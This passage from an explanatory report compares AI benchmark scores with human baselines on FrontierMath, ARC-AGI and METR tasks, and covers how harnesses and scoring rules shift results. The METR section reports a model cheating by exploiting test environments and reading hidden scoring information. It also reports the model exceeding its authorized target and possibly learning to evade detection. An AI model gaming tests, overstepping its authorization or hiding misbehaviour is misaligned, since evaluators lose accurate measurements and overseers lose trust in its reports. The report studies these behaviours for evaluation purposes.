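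Epoch considers the average a slight underestimate of what a well-chosen team could do, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four specialist subjects. Combining the teams fills these gaps, but it also gives people up to eight tries at each problem, while the model had one. If every team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the eight teams would together have solved 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%, of them. They solved only 35%, so they must have succeeded mostly on the same few problems. Epoch suggests that a fair human score on the competition problems is about 20% to 30%, between the average and the combined score.

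AI systems also benefit from extra tries. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight different problems (17%) across the two runs. It would therefore be fair to compare eight teams with eight runs of the model.

### Knowledge, tools and time

FrontierMath covers subjects from number theory to differential geometry, and nobody knows the latest work in all of them. AI models have far broader mathematical knowledge than any one person, but Epoch mainly wanted to compare reasoning, so it chose seven general problems that a good undergraduate could understand. It also chose sixteen advanced problems that suited the experts who had signed up, in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

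This is a sensible choice for comparing reasoning, since people who have never learned what a problem's terms mean will fail it however well they reason. But it makes the competition a poor measure of total capability, because someone who needs answers from all over mathematics benefits from a model's knowledge as much as from its reasoning. Epoch thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if knowledge counted.

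Suppose a benchmark covers ten fields equally. A specialist solves 50% of the problems in her own field and 5% of those in the other nine, which gives her 9.5% overall. A model that solves 20% in every field is 30 points behind her in her own field but 10.5 points ahead on the whole benchmark. If ten such specialists, one from each field, each take the problems in their own field, they solve 50% overall, 30 points more than the model.

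Internet access makes up for some missing knowledge. A topologist can quickly look up a definition from number theory, but she can't learn the subject in an afternoon. The human teams could search the web, while Epoch's usual test lets models run Python code but gives them no web access.

The ban on AI kept the human scores separate from the model's, but it also made the baseline less like ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. An employer deciding whether to hire a mathematician may therefore care more about how well the mathematician does with a model than how well either does alone.

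Time probably held the teams back more than missing knowledge did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A team of five had 22.5 hours of working time between them, or just under an hour per problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch also cites research on machine-learning tasks in which AI systems stopped improving after a while but people kept improving. Firestone recommends giving both sides the same limits, but the result could still depend on the time allowed, since ten minutes each might favour the model and a week each might favour people.

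The prizes may also have affected the result. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem and one for a general problem, plus an extra point for their first correct answer in each subject. A team's first solution in topology was worth three points, while a second general problem was worth one. Teams that wanted the $1,000 first prize had good reason to spend their time on hard problems, but the 19% score counts all problems equally. They might have solved more problems if Epoch had paid them for each correct answer.

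### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

The competition contained a larger share of very hard problems than FrontierMath did at the time. To estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, Epoch calculated a separate success rate for each level of difficulty and weighted it by that level's share of the benchmark. The numbers of solved problems in this table are the only ones that fit Epoch's published percentages:

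| Difficulty | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark | Solved by at least one team | Solved by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (undergraduate) | 17% | 20% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Tier 2 (graduate) | 13% | 40% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tier 3 (research) | 70% | 40% | 2 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

For all the teams combined, the estimate is

0.20 × 4/4 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16 = 0.52.

The same method gives about 30% for the average team. Epoch concluded that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath is between 30% and 50%.

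Epoch then checked the method on the model, whose score on the full benchmark it already knew. The calculation is

0.20 × 1/4 + 0.40 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 2/16 = 0.37,

but o4-mini had scored only 19%. Epoch's possible explanation is that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were easier than most problems in those tiers.

The small number of problems makes such an error likely. Solving a Tier 2 problem adds 13 percentage points to the estimate, while solving a Tier 3 problem adds 2.5. If o4-mini had missed one of the two Tier 2 problems it solved, the estimate would have been 23%, close to its real score. The human estimates depend on the same three Tier 2 problems. If the human estimates are too high by the same proportion as the model's, correcting them would lower 30% and 52% to about 15% and 27%.

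The proportion may not be the same for people. But Epoch chose the competition problems to suit the participants, who would have done worse on subjects they didn't know. So a baseline of 30% to 50% looks too high for teams with this little time.

According to Epoch, o4-mini solved only problems that at least one team had also solved. The table shows that in Tiers 2 and 3 the model solved as many problems as the teams did together, so they solved the same four. All three problems that only people solved were in Tier 1, the easiest tier, which has undergraduate problems. This fits the view that the models of 2025 had a lot of knowledge but few ideas, since specialist knowledge helps least with undergraduate problems. However, three problems are very little evidence.

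Epoch expected AI to clearly pass the 30% to 50% range by the end of 2025. By October of that year, AI systems had together solved 57% of FrontierMath, counting every problem that any of them had solved at least once, slightly more than the 52% estimated for all the human teams combined. In early 2026, a single model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached the top of the range by solving 50% of Tiers 1 to 3.

### What people usually do and what someone can do

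The difference between an average and a combined score can be much larger than it was at MIT. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants received five puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit, and about ten people tried each puzzle. Average success was 76.2% on the 400 training puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. But for 790 of the 800 puzzles (98.8%), at least one person found the solution.

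LeGris and colleagues treat the average as a measure of performance. It shows how well online workers typically do when paid $10 plus a possible $1 bonus. Results varied widely even among these workers. About a third solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

The average also depends on how many attempts the test allows. On the evaluation puzzles, people got 47.8% right on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. In this part of the study, 242 of the 946 people didn't finish. The average would be 55.9% if their remaining puzzles were counted as failed, and 68.9% if they were counted as solved.

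The 98.8% is closer to a measure of competence, because it shows that the puzzles are within human ability. But it isn't the score of any one person, and it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle, there is still an 89% chance that at least one of ten people will solve it.

On some tests, a combined score would be nearly useless. If ten people guessed every answer on a multiple-choice test with four options, at least one of them would be right on about 94% of the questions. Guessing can't explain the results here, because a solver has to produce a whole grid of colours, and at least three people each solved more than 90% of the puzzles.

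The best AI system in the study used GPT-4o to write thousands of programs and solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles within two attempts. It scored 18 percentage points below the average participant and 56 below all participants combined. GPT-6 Astra's 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is far above the average participant's score in H-ARC, but about equal to the scores of the two people who took the private test. These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough.

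Which human score to use depends on the claim. Someone who wants to replace online workers with an AI system should compare it with the average worker. Someone who claims that AI can do something no human can do has to compare it with the best people available, and give them enough time.

A baseline can also measure efficiency. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, testers count each player's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. A model that completed every level but took five times as many actions as people would match them on success but be far less efficient.

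### FrontierMath in 2026

FrontierMath's scores have risen quickly since the MIT competition, but the benchmark has also changed. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, and each problem came out of several weeks of research in the author's own field, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The best model at launch scored about 5% on Tier 4.

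In 2026, Epoch used AI models to look for faulty problems and had mathematicians check the ones the models flagged. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The version released in June has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the ranking of the models stayed similar but all their scores rose, so the faulty problems had made AI look less capable than it was.

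The errors may have lowered the human scores too. If the 23 competition problems were typical, about ten of them had errors, and some teams may have lost credit for good mathematics. Comparing the 19% from 2025 with a model's score on the corrected problems is therefore misleading.

On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private and tests models on those, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers. In September 2026, Astra solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch called Tier 4 saturated.

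This claim of saturation is based on a combined score, which counts a problem as solved if any AI system has solved it at least once. The problem authors could make a similar claim as a group, because each solved their own problem. But each author spent weeks on one problem in a familiar field, while Astra solved almost all of the problems in every field under the limits of a standard test. It is hard to imagine any individual doing that, so Astra almost certainly surpasses every individual mathematician in breadth and speed on this kind of problem.

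How far ahead Astra is remains unknown. The MIT competition had no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human score to compare with Astra's. Also, when a model solves nearly every problem on a test, its score doesn't show how much harder the problems could have been before it failed.

Part of such a score could in principle come from recall, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions. The human teams had no such access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared an earlier model's scores on the problems OpenAI had access to with its scores on the rest. In Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't, which is the opposite of what memorized solutions would produce. In Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch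 doesn't consider either difference statistically significant.

Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Epoch has since turned to problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

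People score zero on this set only because Bloom chose the problems from those that people had failed to solve. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the selection leaves out 565 solved problems on his website, many of which people solved. A list of problems that people had solved and AI had not would be just as biased in people's favor. Comparing AI's 3% with people's 0% therefore doesn't give a fair estimate of the capability gap, although the benchmark is useful for comparing AI systems with one another, and each problem AI solves is one that people had not.

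### Reporting a human baseline

Readers can judge a gap between human and AI scores only if they know how the testers measured human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, recommends stating how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It also recommends describing what resources people could use and how their test differed from the AI system's. If the human score is neither an average nor the same kind of measure as the model's score, the report should justify the choice.

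In mathematics, too, anyone who cites the 35% from the MIT competition should add that it combines eight teams' results, while o4-mini's 22% comes from one run. Epoch published nearly all the details the standard requires, so others can find the weaknesses in its estimates. But good reporting can't make up for having only three Tier 2 problems.

If developers have no human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that they explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point, such as expert judgement. Cost could plausibly make a baseline infeasible for Tier 4. If each problem took a specialist a week, attempting all 43 once would take 43 weeks, and measuring how much specialists differ would require several attempts at some problems or more. Epoch's estimates of how long researchers need are a much cheaper reference point, but they don't show how often researchers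 would succeed.

Testers could spend less by giving each problem in a random sample to several specialists in its field and recording their answers after an hour, a day and a week. They could then report the gap at each of these times instead of choosing one time limit for everyone.

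## Which methods count as solving the task?

A tester who has chosen the people and the time limit still has to decide which methods to accept. Suppose a teacher asks a class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. One pupil finds the formula in a textbook that the teacher has allowed. Another multiplies 101 by 50, skipping the long addition that the teacher wanted the class to practise. A third adds the first few groups of ten and assumes that the other groups follow the same pattern. A fourth copies the answer from the teacher's marking sheet. All four write 5,050. Most teachers would accept the textbook and the multiplication and reject the copying, but they would disagree about the unchecked pattern.

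Deciding which methods count can change an AI system's result more than a new model does. The clearest example is a test by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR summarizes a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon isn't how long the model itself runs.

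People attempt the tasks first, and the average time of those who succeed serves as the measure of a task's difficulty. METR then finds the model's success rate on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that falls as human time rises. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With h = 8 hours and b = 1, the model has an 89% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. An employer who needs an 80% success rate would get only two hours from the same curve.

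To estimate the curve, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few it couldn't do, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and an entire day. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained hidden information about how the scoring worked.

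METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was only twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months.

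A few runs on long tasks can be enough to cause such a difference. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks. Of its ten runs on 16-hour tasks, four are honest successes, three are failures and three are cheats. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A curve through the one-hour and 16-hour success rates gives a horizon of about 10, 24 or 91 hours, respectively. The two longer horizons exceed the length of any task in the example, so they depend entirely on extrapolating the curve.

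METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. All the figures also depend on how well METR detected the cheating, and METR thinks the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

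The 11.3-hour figure is the best of these estimates of what work the model will complete without cheating, although any cheating METR missed would make it too high. It may underestimate what the model *could* do, because the model may have cheated on some tasks it was able to solve. Discarding the runs with cheating doesn't fix this, because if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them removes likely failures and makes the horizon too long. To measure what the model could do, the tester would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

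Decisions about the human data matter less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend can be fairly reliable even if the individual horizons aren't. However, this analysis concerned human times, and the rule on cheating could also affect the trend if newer models cheat more than older ones.

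### After GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week. This figure is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show which of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was closest.

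Cheating may also have become less common. OpenAI tested what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. If so, the three ways of calculating a horizon would give similar figures, all of them too high.

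METR's original tasks were all scored automatically. In a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for judgement. One of the new tasks required models to design AI evaluations. METR's own researchers scored the designs and, Newsroom America reports, found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its office. Models can fool human judges too, but they can't satisfy a person just by finding a fault in a scoring program.

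### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can change a score even if nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which a player's score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

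The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls *compaction*.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so that the model had to figure out the game again each time. The model also lost its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much.

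For GPT-6 Astra, these memory features mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

Whether the harness matters more than a new model depends on which models are compared. On the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a gain of about 7 points. The two settings added more than that, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. But GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was 55 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and changing the harness added another 37 points, bringing it to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% directly with the 7.8%. Those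 reports credited the new model with the effect of the harness as well.

ARC Prize says the two scores measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It doesn't claim that either shows GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. OpenAI argues that tests rarely measure a model in isolation and recommends the settings its own products use. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cited the 99.9% score as evidence that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

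OpenAI has a good argument when the comparison is with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning limits only the model, which is the kind of unfairness Firestone describes. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it gives every model the same interface. The choice of harness doesn't necessarily change whether people or models score higher. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which is more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored on them with either harness. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are above 48%, though they come from a different set of games.

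Other harnesses give a model more than memory. In one called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, compared with an official 30.16%. To interpret the higher score, a reader would need to know how much of the solution came from the harness. By Chollet's reasoning, anything the harness's designers knew about the games counts as prior knowledge, not as the model's ability to learn.

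### Four ways to get a right answer

The pupils in the opening example illustrate four cases that a tester should keep apart. The different views of capability would probably score them as follows:

| Case | Only results count | The method decides | Human methods are not the standard | Measure abilities separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted aid | Full credit if users will have the aid too | Credit for what the solver adds | Full credit if people get the same aid | Scores with and without the aid |
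| Unintended but valid shortcut | Full credit | Credit only if it takes the ability under test | Full credit if it works on varied cases | Credit for the ability it does take |
| Right answer without a justification | Full credit if users need only the answer | Credit for the guess but not for a proof | Credit if such guesses are reliable | Separate marks for answer and justification |
| Exploiting the scoring | None, because real work has no marking sheet | None | None, because it fails on other problems | None, with a separate record of how often it happens |

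Whether an aid should be allowed depends on what it can supply. Epoch AI allowed web search when it tested models on FrontierMath through their web apps, because the problems are not public and solvers may look up papers. On a public puzzle, a search might turn up the answer, and the test would then measure how well the model searches. Web search made no visible difference in Epoch's test, where GPT-5 Pro got the same score on Tier 4 in a run with it and a run without it.

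Views differ on whether an answer without justification counts as a solution, depending on what the answer is for. FrontierMath gave o3-mini-high full credit for answers that relied on guessed steps, whereas First Proof's referees required complete proofs. An engineer who can quickly test a formula may not need a proof, but a mathematician who wants to build on the formula needs one.

The views differ least on exploitation, but exploitation can be hard to tell from a shortcut. Changing the numbers is one check, and it would catch the pupil who copied the marking sheet but not the one who multiplied. A second scoring method should still accept good work but may reject work that only satisfied a faulty scoring program. Neither check helps when a solver breaks a rule and still does the job. If a task forbids a certain software library and a model uses it to write a working program, that is cheating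 under METR's definition. An employer might still accept the program, unless the library was forbidden for a good reason, such as its licence.

Someone assessing cyber risks would still consider exploitation when it earns no marks. A model that finds flaws in a test environment without being asked may be able to find them in other software, so the same run can count as a failure at programming and as evidence of a dangerous ability.

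### What evaluators should publish

Readers can apply their own rule only if they know how many runs fall into each category on each task. In the example with 16-hour tasks, they can calculate all three success rates from the counts of four honest successes, three failures and three cheats, but not from the single figure of 40%. Evaluators should also report different kinds of cheating separately, so that a reader can accept use of the forbidden library and still reject a stolen answer. They can do this without publishing detailed descriptions of the exploits that later models might learn from.

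The counts are hard to interpret without knowing conditions such as the exact instructions, the tools and memory the harness provides, the model's settings and how the evaluators looked for cheating. The same applies to the human results. METR's task times come from successful attempts, and ARC-AGI-3's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so both leave out people who failed.

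Evaluators should also say who could veto their report. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

Evaluators should choose one main rule before they see the results, as METR does by counting cheating as failure. Otherwise a developer could advertise whichever score is highest.
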